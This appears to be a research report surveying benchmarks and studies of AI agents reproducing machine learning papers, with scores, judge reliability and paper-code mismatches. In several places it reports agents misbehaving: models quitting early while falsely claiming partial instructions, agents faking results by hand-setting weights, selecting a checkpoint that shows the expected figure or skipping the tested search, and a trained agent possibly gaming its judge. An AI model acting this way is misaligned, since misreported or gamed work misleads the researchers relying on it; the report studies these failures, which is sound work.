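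When one function is missing, the task is close to rerunning the code, and each further missing function makes it more like reimplementing. The paper, data and software stay the same, so any fall in success must come from the missing code. AutoExperiment draws on only four papers, so its results may not hold for others. It also leaves out some of the hardest parts of reimplementing, such as deciding how to organise the program and which experiment to run.

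*FrontierCS 2* (2026), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applies the idea to a paper's whole contribution. The researchers delete the code for the new method and leave everything it depends on. The agent must write a replacement that beats the original on the paper's tests. It can submit as many patches as it likes and gets a score for each one on a practice set.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 28 of 48 tasks on this benchmark, or 58%. Two versions of Gemini 4 passed 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. Agents had five hours per task and no internet access. To pass, they had to beat the published researchers' code on every measure and every hidden test. On one database task, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of any agent but failed because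 it fell short on two of 24 test items.

These results suggest that the best agents can replace a missing method when they have the surrounding code, and often improve on it. They are not reproduction rates, because an agent can pass without using the paper's method, which a reproduction must use. The 48 tasks also cover databases, cryptography and other areas of computer science besides machine learning.

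### Stronger models without the code

Nobody appears to have published RECLAIM results for Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The closest evidence on how such models do without the authors' code comes from other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, has 93 tasks based on papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Agents get the paper, a description of the experiment to reproduce and the required scientific software, but not the reference solution. The median time limit is seven hours per task.

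The agents must submit a workflow that runs from start to finish. As in PaperBench, the graders rerun it on a clean system and score only what that run produces. An attempt counts as a full reproduction if it earns more than 90% of the points in a weighted rubric.

The developers tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, including GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The best combination fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments (14%), and 71 experiments were not fully reproduced by any agent. The 14% is close to the 15% in RECLAIM, but the similarity means little because simulating an antenna requires different knowledge from running a machine learning experiment, and the 90% threshold is stricter in some ways than a tolerance on one number.

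Comparing partial with full success is more useful. Average scores on *PAPERBENCHX* ranged from 28% to 59%, far above the rates of full reproduction. Agents often set up and ran the experiment but failed at validation, which involves analyzing the outputs and showing that they support the paper's claim.

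## Rebuilding a method from the paper alone

On papers without released code, RECLAIM's best agent reproduced 15% of its targets, each a single number from a different paper. PaperBench covers all of a paper's main experiments and gives credit for partial work. The best agent in its main test scored 21.0% in April 2025. In August 2026 a developer reported 93.0%, but on a variant in which the graders never run the code.

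### How a PaperBench attempt works

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the ICML 2024 conference had selected for talks or as "spotlights". They left out papers that needed several computers, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from people, as well as papers with too little detail to work from. They wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. This selection favours clear papers whose authors are willing to answer questions, so the benchmark is probably easier in that respect than a random sample.

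Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, with between 69 and 1,963 in each, but every paper counts equally towards the final score. When an author cleared up something ambiguous in the paper, the answer went into an addendum that the agents also receive, so they know slightly more than an ordinary reader.

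An attempt goes through five steps:

1. The agent receives the paper, the addendum and general instructions. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to decide for itself which experiments matter.
2. It writes and tests its code. It may search the web, but it may not use the authors' code or anyone else's reimplementation. In the 2025 tests it had one Nvidia A10 graphics processor and up to 12 hours.
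3. It hands in a folder of code with a script that should run every experiment from start to finish.
4. The testers copy the folder to a clean machine and run the script.
5. The judge grades each criterion separately. An attempt without a script fails every criterion about execution or results.

One of the 20 papers shows how the criteria build on each other. It presents a method for predicting which questions a language model will start to get wrong after someone corrects its answer to another question. A code criterion requires a program that generates the model's answers to a set of test questions and marks them, but an agent can meet it without ever running the program. An execution criterion requires evidence that a stripped-down version of the prediction method ran on every model and dataset in one of the paper's tables. A results criterion requires the stripped-down version to predict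 less well than the full one.

### Where the first agents lost points

Starace and colleagues tested six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored 6% or less. These runs used a basic scaffold that let the model stop at any time. All the models except Claude often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Some justified stopping by falsely claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

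The researchers then built an iterative scaffold that removed the model's option to stop and prompted it at every turn to take only the next step. This raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%. The 21.0% is therefore the best score in the main test but not in the study. In a longer run of 36 hours, o1 reached 26.0%.

The scores for each type of criterion show where the points went:

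| Agent | Whole rubric | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, iterative scaffold | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, basic scaffold | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, iterative scaffold | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, iterative scaffold, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

Agents earned nearly all their credit by writing code that looked right. Claude met about a third of the code criteria, by weight, but less than 1% of the results criteria. The iterative scaffold more than doubled o1's code score but didn't measurably change its execution score, so the extra work went into writing programs rather than getting them to run. Tripling the time limit raised the execution score slightly and left the code score unchanged.

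The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of an allowed 12 hours. Few of the papers' experiments could finish in 5.5 minutes, so most attempts must have left out the training runs or cut them to almost nothing. That alone would explain much of the missing credit.

Starace and colleagues also noticed that no agent planned how to use its limited time. The models could write long, sensible plans but did not carry them out. In early trials, some never read the whole paper, and o1 tended to attempt the entire task in a single message.

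Scores also varied widely between papers and between runs. Claude averaged 41% on a paper about fitting simulators to data and 5% on one about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The smaller model o3-mini tried the simulator paper three times with the iterative scaffold and scored 68%, 54% and 14%. An average over 20 papers with three runs each is fairly stable, but one attempt at one paper is a poor predictor of the same agent's next score.

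### Scores when only the code counts

Running every submission takes time and GPUs, so Starace and colleagues also released a lighter version called PaperBench Code-Dev. It skips the run on the clean machine, and the judge grades only the 3,674 criteria about code. With the iterative scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this version, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The score is higher because Code-Dev leaves out the execution and results criteria, which had pulled down o1's average. On the code criteria alone, o1 had scored 43.3% in the full benchmark.

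Starace and colleagues describe the two versions as only weakly correlated. For o1 the correlation was 0.48, which means that differences in the Code-Dev score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The line that best fits o1's results, in percentage points, is

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5

A Code-Dev score of 43.4% corresponds to about 24.5% on this line, and a score of 93% to about 47%. The second figure is only an illustration of how far code that a judge accepts can fall short of reproducing a paper. It extends a line fitted to one early model, o1, far beyond that model's average, and a newer agent may be much better at getting its code to run.

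The high scores from 2026 are both for Code-Dev. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a score of 63.5% for its model, averaged over five runs. In August, Alibaba's AI group Qwen reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. These scores are easy to mistake for results on the full benchmark because the discussion of results in *Kimi K2.5* and Qwen's results table both use the plain name "PaperBench". Moonshot labels the score as Code-Dev elsewhere in its report, and Qwen does so in a note below its table. Neither company gives a score on the full benchmark.

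| Reported | Model | Score | What counts | Scaffold | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | Everything | Basic | o3-mini |
| April 2025 | o1 | 24.4% | Everything | Iterative | o3-mini |
| April 2025 | o1 | 43.4% | Code only | Iterative | o3-mini |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1% | Code only | Not stated | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | Code only | Not stated | Not stated |
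| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | Code only | Not stated | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | Code only | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | Code only | Basic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Code only | Basic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Code only | Basic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Code only | Basic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
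| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Code only | Basic | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The scores of 21%, 63.5% and 93% don't form a single trend, because the rise from 21% to 63.5% comes partly from a change of test. The Code-Dev scores aren't a reliable series either, since the judge or the scaffold may have changed between groups of scores. No model appears in more than one group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from any such changes.

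The judge's accuracy matters more as scores approach 100%. PaperBench's original judge was least accurate on code, and Qwen does not report how well Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with human graders on these criteria. A judge that passed all the correct code and half of the faulty code would raise a true score of 86% to 93%.

Newer models may also have memorized the answers, because the original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but they warned that later models might have learned the code in training. A list of forbidden websites doesn't prevent this. Memorizing the code would help only up to a point, though, since it is often incomplete and would not get a perfect score itself.

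Qwen3.8-Max comes first on only one of the 12 coding benchmarks in Qwen's table, PaperBench. Claude Fable 5 or another model leads on the other 11, sometimes by a wide margin. Qwen3.8-Max's lead on PaperBench may come from something specific to that test, such as remembered code or a style that suits the judge, or the model may be good at this kind of work.

Comparisons within one group are safer. Qwen3.8-Max scored 28 points higher than its predecessor on the same papers, and four models from different families or generations scored above 80%. Only a very lenient judge would give all of these scores to agents with 2025 abilities, so agents have almost certainly become much better at turning a paper into plausible code. The Code-Dev scores don't measure whether that code runs or gives the published results. Agents score much lower on tests that check results. On PRBench, a 2026 physics benchmark,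 the best agent averaged 34% and no agent completely reproduced a paper.

### Systems that plan before they write

Some researchers have built software for this one job instead of relying on a general agent. PaperCoder, the system from the Paper2Code project, works in fixed stages. A language model first plans the whole program, deciding which files it needs, what each one does and in what order to write them, since a training script, for example, depends on the files that define the model and load the data. The system then writes the files one at a time, using the paper, the plan and the files already written. A model can then debug the program by reading the error messages from a trial run and correcting the files.

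These stages address several of the faults that Starace and colleagues saw in 2025. The system can't stop after two files if the plan lists twelve. It has to consider the whole paper before writing anything, and each file has a stated purpose that the others can rely on. But a mistake in the plan spreads to every file. A debugging stage will find the mistake only if the program crashes, and a wrong formula usually doesn't cause a crash.

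Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists Code-Dev scores for PaperCoder and two similar systems as of April 2026:

| Model | PaperCoder | AutoReproduce | HiRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 51.1% | – | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.8% | 41.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.9% | 31.8% | 45.7% |
| o3-mini | – | 48.5% | – |

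With the same model, the choice of system changes the score by 13 to 17 points. HiRAS scores highest in every row where it appears, while PaperCoder and AutoReproduce each win one of their two direct comparisons.

The o3-mini scores give a rough idea of how much a system like AutoReproduce helps a weak model. In the 2025 tests, o3-mini earned 5.1% of the credit for code with the basic scaffold and 16.4% with the iterative one. With AutoReproduce, it earned 48.5%. The judges may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold increase over the iterative scaffold.

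Specialised systems' advantage over general agents may have been temporary. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.9% in Moonshot's tests and Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% with the basic scaffold, well above the 64.1% for HiRAS with Claude Sonnet. Stronger models probably do much of this planning without a fixed procedure. A specialised system might still improve their scores, but Wizwand lists no result for one using a model from the 2026 groups.

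### Recreating a figure in one hour

Writing a PaperBench rubric by hand takes weeks, which makes it hard to produce enough tasks to train an agent. Falck and colleagues automated the process for Replica, published in August 2026. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find and black out the figures that show results in 100 well-known papers, then checked every task by hand. This gave 310 tasks, each with one missing figure. The agent receives the rest of the paper, including the figure's caption. It has 60 minutes on one seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor, so it often has to run a smaller version of the original experiment, as faithful as it can make it.

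In the photograph-cropping paper invented earlier, the new cropping raised accuracy from 77.1% to 78.4%. Suppose that training each classifier properly takes ten hours. An agent could scale the experiment down by shortening both training runs equally, and get perhaps 61% and 60%. It couldn't reproduce the 78.4% this way, but it could still test whether the new cropping helps.

A careless reduction can invalidate the comparison. If the agent shortens training only for the classifier without the new cropping, the new method wins because it trained longer. If the agent keeps five categories that are easy to tell apart, both classifiers may reach 99%, which would hide any difference between them. And if it tests on only 200 pictures, a real gap of one percentage point will be too small to distinguish from noise. The agent has to know which parts of the experiment the claim depends on, keep those,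 and save time on everything else.

People who know the work well can disagree about whether a reduction is fair. Falck and colleagues showed attempts by their agent, Faraday, to authors from four of the original papers. The comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a complaint that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

Recent papers were harder for every agent, perhaps because their experiments are larger and the models' training data contains less about them. Papers on language models were the hardest, and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. This makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in scaling experiments down, since a statistical method from the 1990s may fit into the hour without any reduction.

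### Training a small model to direct a large one

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model with 27 billion weights, that Falck and colleagues trained on Replica. It can run commands itself or hand programming work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much as a researcher would. It gives Codex an instruction and a deadline, reads what Codex did, and decides what to do next. It can also run several copies of Codex at once. By one outside estimate, the model inside Codex is more than a hundred times larger than Faraday.

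The training used 242 tasks from machine learning papers. In each round, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and the judge scored every attempt three times to reduce noise. The training program then adjusted the model's weights to make behaviour from the better attempts more likely and behaviour from the worse ones less likely. The judge also marked which steps had helped or hurt, so that the program did not treat a good decision in a failed attempt the same as the mistake that caused the failure.

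Falck and colleagues held out another 68 tasks, from papers that apply AI to chemistry, physics and other sciences. On 60% of these, Faraday's average over eight attempts beat both Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Three equally good agents would each have come first on about a third of the tasks. The margins were modest, with Faraday improving on Claude by 6% and on Codex by 8% on average. Faraday beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had been trained on those.

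Access to Codex doesn't explain the lead. The same small model also had Codex before its training, but it was the weakest agent tested and did worse than Codex on its own. Better instructions don't seem to explain the lead either. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite Codex's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's comments on earlier attempts, and the final prompt barely improved Codex's score.

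To see what Faraday did differently, the researchers read the attempts in which it beat its rivals by the most. The rivals had often produced the expected picture without testing what the original experiment tested:

- **Voyager.** This agent plays the video game Minecraft and builds up a library of skills. The figure shows whether those skills help with tasks it has not met before. Faraday ran a phase in which the agent learned its skills and then tried them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library that already contained skills for solving the new tasks.
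- **Learning precise timing.** The figure shows small neural networks that have learned to produce a regular on-off signal. Training failed at first for both Faraday and Codex. When Faraday's copy of Codex began to set the network's weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. Codex on its own pushed the network towards the answer through its starting weights and then picked a saved version that showed the expected result.
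- **Darwin Gödel Machine.** This system improves a coding agent by repeatedly changing it and keeping the useful versions. The figure tests whether the improvements carry over to other models and tasks. Faraday ran a small version of the search and tested the best agent it had found. The rival wrote an "improved" agent itself and skipped the search.
- **GNoME.** The figure shows how more training data improves predictions of the forces on atoms. Faraday repeated each data size five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt ran each size once.

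These cases illustrate unfaithful shortcuts well, but they come from the widest gaps and don't show how often the rivals took them. The judge's average scores are less dramatic. Faraday scored higher than both rivals for the depth of its experiments, for supporting the paper's claim and for matching the figure, but it only equalled Claude for scientific honesty and for implementing the method faithfully.

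### How far to trust Faraday's lead

The judge was Codex with GPT-5.5, which was also one of the competitors and a tool that Faraday used. It showed no obvious sign of favouring its own work, since it scored Claude above Codex. A greater worry is that Faraday spent its whole training learning to raise this judge's scores, so part of its lead could be skill at getting high scores from this judge. Testing on new papers doesn't rule this out, because the same judge graded them. The failed attempt to improve Codex's prompt is some evidence against this explanation, because that attempt could also draw on the judge's comments and they scarcely helped.

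Falck and colleagues also asked human experts to compare 41 of Faraday's attempts with those by Claude and Codex. They picked cases where the judge had already rated Faraday well ahead. The experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both others in 29 cases, or about 71%, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This suggests that experts usually agree with the judge when it strongly favors Faraday. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on a typical task.

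Another comparison used tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. The judge and an expert ranked pairs of attempts the same way about 60% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other about 65% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. These cases were unusually difficult, but they suggest that experts don't firmly agree on what makes one imperfect reproduction better than another. A 6% difference in average score is small compared with that uncertainty.

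Faraday's training covered only one-hour tasks. The researchers tested whether the skill carries over to larger experiments by choosing one figure from each of eight papers and allowing resources closer to the originals, up to eight hours on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors. Faraday had a higher average than Claude and beat it on five of the eight. Two equally good agents would often produce that result, so the test doesn't settle whether the skill carries over.

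Faraday also failed to reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues are confident are sound, so they don't treat a failure by Faraday as evidence against the original paper.

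## Details the paper leaves out and code that differs from it

An agent that rebuilds a method has to settle many details that the paper doesn't mention. Falck and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because a paper compresses the research behind it. Released code fills many of the gaps, but it can differ from the paper. When it does, the agent has to work out which version produced the published number.

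### What is missing or contradictory

Gaps and conflicts turn up at every stage of an experiment:

- Hyperparameters. One paper's headline result comes from a large image classifier, but its code repository gives a training command only for a smaller model. The large model's starting weights, picture size and fine-tuning settings are all missing. An agent noticed this in tests by Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*.
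- Data preparation. A paper describes training a classifier on original pictures of handwritten digits together with artificially altered ones. The released program loads only the altered ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, list this among their examples.
- Data splits. A study of brain maps reports testing its model on 1,000 random divisions of the data. Its code runs 68 fixed divisions, one for each brain region. An AI reviewer found the mismatch in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).
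- Evaluation scripts. Another paper in SciCoQA defines a language model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code records 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model with three correct answers out of ten gets 0.3 from the formula and 1 from the code.
- Stopping rules. Training can produce a series of saved models, and someone has to choose which one to report. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) audits released code for finding anomalous graphs and records where it makes such selections using the test answers.
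- Compute used. Only 20 of RECLAIM's 100 compute estimates came straight from the paper. Without this figure, a reproducer can't easily tell that a run which finished in an hour was far too short.
- Settings that differ. One paper gives a learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, of 0.0001. Its code uses 0.001, according to *ReproBridge* (2026). In RECLAIM, a released configuration or model description contradicted the paper for seven papers.

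An unstated stopping rule can make an honest reproduction look like a failure. Suppose ten saved models are equally good, and their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten should score about 1.5 points above their true average. If the paper reports that score, a reproducer who chooses a model without looking at test scores should expect to fall about 1.5 points short, even with perfect code.

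The effect of a mismatch also depends on the kind of reproduction. Rerunning the code usually hides it, because the faulty or undocumented step was probably used to produce the published number. A reimplementation that follows the paper omits the step and gets a different number, which looks like the agent's mistake. *ReproBridge* points out that code can run and give compatible numbers while still contradicting the paper. In one of its examples, the code's training objective squares a distance that the paper leaves unsquared.

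### An audit of 100 NeurIPS papers

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues measure how common these problems are. They built an auditing system, AuditOwl, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the conference's main track. It could retrieve code for 87 of them.

In AuditOwl, an agent compared each paper's scientific claims with the code, and an independent second pass then tried to refute the agent's findings. This left 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. AuditOwl rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between paper and code, but it also found ordinary bugs and serious methodological errors. For about half of the findings, it wrote a small program to check the finding.

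AuditOwl also tried to trace results back to the code that produces them, and found code for every traced result in only 8% of papers. The true share may be higher, since the agent could have overlooked some scripts, but a working link to a repository is weak evidence that all of a paper's results can be rerun.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two findings (1.7%) incorrect and ten more trivial. The 95% confidence interval for the share of incorrect findings is about 0.5% to 6%, so a discrepancy that AuditOwl reports is very likely to be real. The check didn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

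### How many mismatches models miss

Measuring how many mismatches between papers and their code a model misses requires a set of known ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, using complaints on GitHub and published reproduction reports, many of them from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They added 543 artificial ones by having GPT-5 alter a few lines at a time in the code of 204 other papers.

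SciCoQA counts a mismatch between paper and code only if it changes the method's logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. It excludes ordinary bugs, as well as default settings that differ from the paper if the user can select the paper's value in a configuration file or on the command line. Excluding such defaults is sensible, but an agent that uses them can run the wrong experiment even when SciCoQA would treat the repository as consistent with the paper.

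The researchers gave 22 models each paper and its code in a single prompt and asked for a list of discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, finding 43 of the 92 each, or 46.7%. The type of mismatch made a large difference. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on real and artificial cases together:

| Type | Real example | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code lacks a step in the paper | Each computer in a network should take several training steps before sharing its results, but the program stops after one | 67 | 62.7% |
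| The code does something different | A penalty meant for negative values applies to positive ones | 475 | 56.4% |
| The paper lacks a step in the code | The network includes batch normalization, which rescales signals between layers, and the paper never mentions it | 93 | 41.9% |

The last type, a step that is in the code but not in the paper, is the hardest to find. A model can check whether each step in the paper appears in the code, but to find steps the paper omits, it has to pick out the few lines that affect the science from thousands that no paper would describe. This type also does the most damage to a reimplementation, because an agent without the code has no way of knowing that the step exists.

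*Dude* (2026) describes a system designed to address this difficulty. It searches in both directions, with some agents extracting claims from the paper and others from the code. Another agent discards trivial details from the code and checks whether the paper describes the rest.

Discrepancies are also harder to find in long repositories. GPT-5 found 77.5% of all cases when the last relevant file lay within the first 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, but 50.7% when it lay beyond 131,000. An agent that opens files one at a time may avoid some of this loss. The SciCoQA models could not do this, and the newest of them dates from February 2026, so current agents can probably do better than 46.7%.

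Most of the mismatches the models reported were real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 predictions, from 20 papers, that matched no known mismatch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were correct 94% of the time, GPT-5's 86% and those of the small open model GPT-OSS 20B 67%. Together, the confirmed predictions and the known mismatches came to 129 across the 20 papers, excluding minor ones. That is more than six per paper, close to AuditOwl's median of seven, although the two projects define a discrepancy differently. No model found more than 64% of the 129.

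A check with high precision but low recall is useful for finding mismatches between a paper and its code but poor at confirming that there are none. If a paper has four mismatches and a model finds each with a probability of 46.7%, independently of the others, it will find at least one 92% of the time and all four only 5% of the time.

### GitHub issues as a record of real obstacles

Many discrepancies never trouble anyone. Li and colleagues therefore started from the obstacles that users had actually reported. People who can't get a paper's code to work often open an issue, a public complaint or question on the project's GitHub page. The researchers collected 7,553 issues about reproduction for 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. They sorted the issues into four categories:

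- The program crashes at the start.
- It crashes later, during training or evaluation.
- It has the wrong setup without any crash, for instance because the released configuration or weights don't match the paper.
- It finishes and gives a number that disagrees with the paper.

Wrong setup was the largest category at every conference, accounting for 52% to 59% of issues. Users report missing and mismatched material more often than broken dependencies, which get more attention because they stop the program.

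Li and colleagues then gave agents each paper and a copy of its repository, without the issues, the internet or permission to run anything. The agents had to predict which obstacles users would meet. A judge, GPT-5.5, compared the first ten predictions with the real issues. An exact match had to identify the same problem and the same trigger, while a loose match only had to concern a related problem. These are the results for the 280 ICLR 2026 papers:

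| Agent | Issues matched exactly | Issues matched exactly or loosely | Papers with an exact match | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25.4% | 58.1% | 59.7% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 21.7% | 54.1% | 52.0% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 19.3% | 53.1% | 47.6% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini in Codex | 13.4% | 43.4% | 33.0% | $0.22 |

One exact match involved the README for image reconstruction software. The authors seem to have copied its command for testing on real measurements from the instructions for simulated data. The agent saw that the test script didn't accept the command's options and that it looked for the weights in a folder on a developer's own computer. A user had reported that the same command failed.

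GPT-5.5 found at least one reported problem for about 90% of papers, but this figure includes loose matches, and some of those are very loose. For example, the agent noted that the large image classifier had no training recipe, while the user had complained about loading the finished model. The judge accepted this as a loose match because both points concerned the same model. The 59.7% figure for exact matches better indicates how often an agent finds the problems a user will run into.

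Li and colleagues also ran the agents on repositories whose owners had since fixed a reported problem. The agents still reported the old problem for at most 3.5% of papers, which suggests that they respond to real faults instead of listing the same generic warnings. The test ignores findings unrelated to the fixed problem, so it doesn't measure how many of the agents' findings are correct. The researchers checked this more directly on 89 papers that had a single reported issue, which the agent's top finding didn't match. They found concrete support for all 89 findings, which suggests that users report only some of the problems.

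GPT-5.5 did best on wrong setups and immediate crashes, which are often visible in a README or configuration file. It did worse on late crashes and wrong numbers, which often show up only when someone runs the code. Reading the repository is therefore a low-effort first step, but it can't replace running the experiment.

### Why trying every option is rarely affordable

Suppose the paper on photograph cropping from earlier leaves out four choices: the batch size (how many pictures the program processes at once), the schedule for lowering the learning rate, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the padding around each crop. If each has three plausible options, the number of combinations is

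3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The average reimplementation in RECLAIM needs 19.1 H100-hours. At that size, running each of the 81 combinations once would take about 1,550 H100-hours, compared with 1,888 for all 400 attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark. At the $2 an hour they assume, this would cost about $3,100, or about $9,300 with three seeds per combination. The search is practical only for very small experiments. SharpZO's experiment takes 13 minutes, so 81 runs would take about 18 hours on one processor.

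Even with unlimited compute, the search could produce false matches. If each of the 80 wrong combinations has a 5% chance of landing within the tolerance, about four will match the published number by luck, and the agent could report any of them as a successful reproduction.

The agent can reduce the number of runs by separating the choices. The first three also affect the standard classifier, which the paper reports at 77.1%. The agent can reproduce that number first, with at most 27 combinations, and then try three kinds of padding with the new cropping. That takes at most 30 runs instead of 81. If the agent could check each of the four choices separately, it would need only 12 checks, some of which might not require training.

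### How to fill a gap

The sources suggest an order of work that leaves the expensive run until last:

1. List every setting that the experiment needs, and note where each value comes from. This exposes the gaps before the agent fills them without noticing.
2. Search the appendix and the supplement. Salunkhe and colleagues downloaded the supplementary files for their papers because some authors release code only there.
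3. Read the configuration files and the commands that launch the experiments. A command can override a default, so the value in the main program may not be the one that the authors used.
4. Follow the citations. If the paper adopts its training procedure from earlier work, the missing setting may be in that paper or its code.
5. If the paper and the code disagree, record both values. RECLAIM's judge follows the paper, which is reasonable when the aim is to test the described method. Someone who wants to know where the published number came from should try the code's value as well.
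6. If nothing turns up, choose the most conventional option and write the assumption down before seeing a result.
7. Test each rebuilt part against a quantity in the paper. The number of examples left after filtering can confirm the data preparation, the number of weights can confirm the network, and the baseline score can confirm most of the training program.
8. Only then run the full experiment. If it misses, change the most doubtful assumption first, and report every combination tried.

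The successful agents in RECLAIM followed step 7 when they had to rebuild part of a method. When they changed released code, they disclosed the change and showed that it did not alter the graded calculation.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran such a check when it repaired the scoring program for CQ-DINO, the object detector described earlier. The authors' scorer could not handle the full set of pictures, so the agent compared its wrapper with that scorer on a subset before using the wrapper on the full set. Without this comparison, a match with the published result could have been a coincidence, and a mismatch could have come from either the detector or the wrapper.

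When the authors released no code, the agent has to check its results against the numbers in the paper. This check requires no unusual programming skill, yet agents skipped it in 63 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts. That fits a broader claim by Falck and colleagues that the best agents are proficient engineers but struggle with many scientific aspects of replication. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which presents early evidence from two case studies. That is weak support for a general claim about replication, but the skipped checks in RECLAIM are consistent with it.

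Only the people who ran the experiment can fill some gaps. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a procedure for asking them. Authors first fill in a checklist of the results their code should reproduce and the conditions it needs. An agent compares the code with the paper, runs the code where feasible, and drafts GitHub issues asking for whatever is missing or unclear. A human reviewer approves each request before the authors have to answer it, and the agent then checks the revised code.

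## Agents and human replicators compared on success, time and cost

Two studies have given people and AI agents the same machine learning papers to reproduce. In early 2025, experts who had 48 hours to rebuild a paper's experiments from its text beat OpenAI's o1. In a study published in June 2026, people who reran released code finished about twice as fast with an agent as without one. The results are compatible because rerunning code is much easier than reimplementing it, and agents improved a great deal between the two studies.

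### PhD researchers against o1

Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. All had passed a technical test. As a group, they made three independent attempts at each of four PaperBench papers, and each person was assigned the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks with one graphics processor, usually the same type as the agents'. They couldn't look at the original code, but they could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline measures experts working with the AI assistants of early 2025.

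After a week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best continue. They counted hours from timesheets, including time when an experiment ran unattended. One of the four remaining attempts ended after 24 hours, so the main comparison covers three papers. On those three papers, the experts scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The agent, o1 in the iterative scaffold, scored 26.6% in a run extended to 36 hours.

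The researchers also graded copies of the work saved along the way. At first o1 was ahead, having written a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly rose after that. The experts scored little in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 only after 24 hours.

The experts' lead was largest on the criteria that are hardest to meet:

| Attempt | Code | Execution | Results |
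|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1, 36 hours, all 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

The two rows cover different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough. The experts scored 1.7 times as high as o1 on code and about six times as high on results. But even the experts met less than a tenth of the results criteria, by weight, within 48 hours.

The selection of attempts also favoured people, because the experts' score comes from the most promising of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is an average over three runs. On the same three papers, o1's ordinary 12-hour runs averaged 20.0%, and the best run at each paper averaged 25.6%. This suggests that picking o1's best runs would have added about six points, less than half of the 15-point gap between o1 and the experts.

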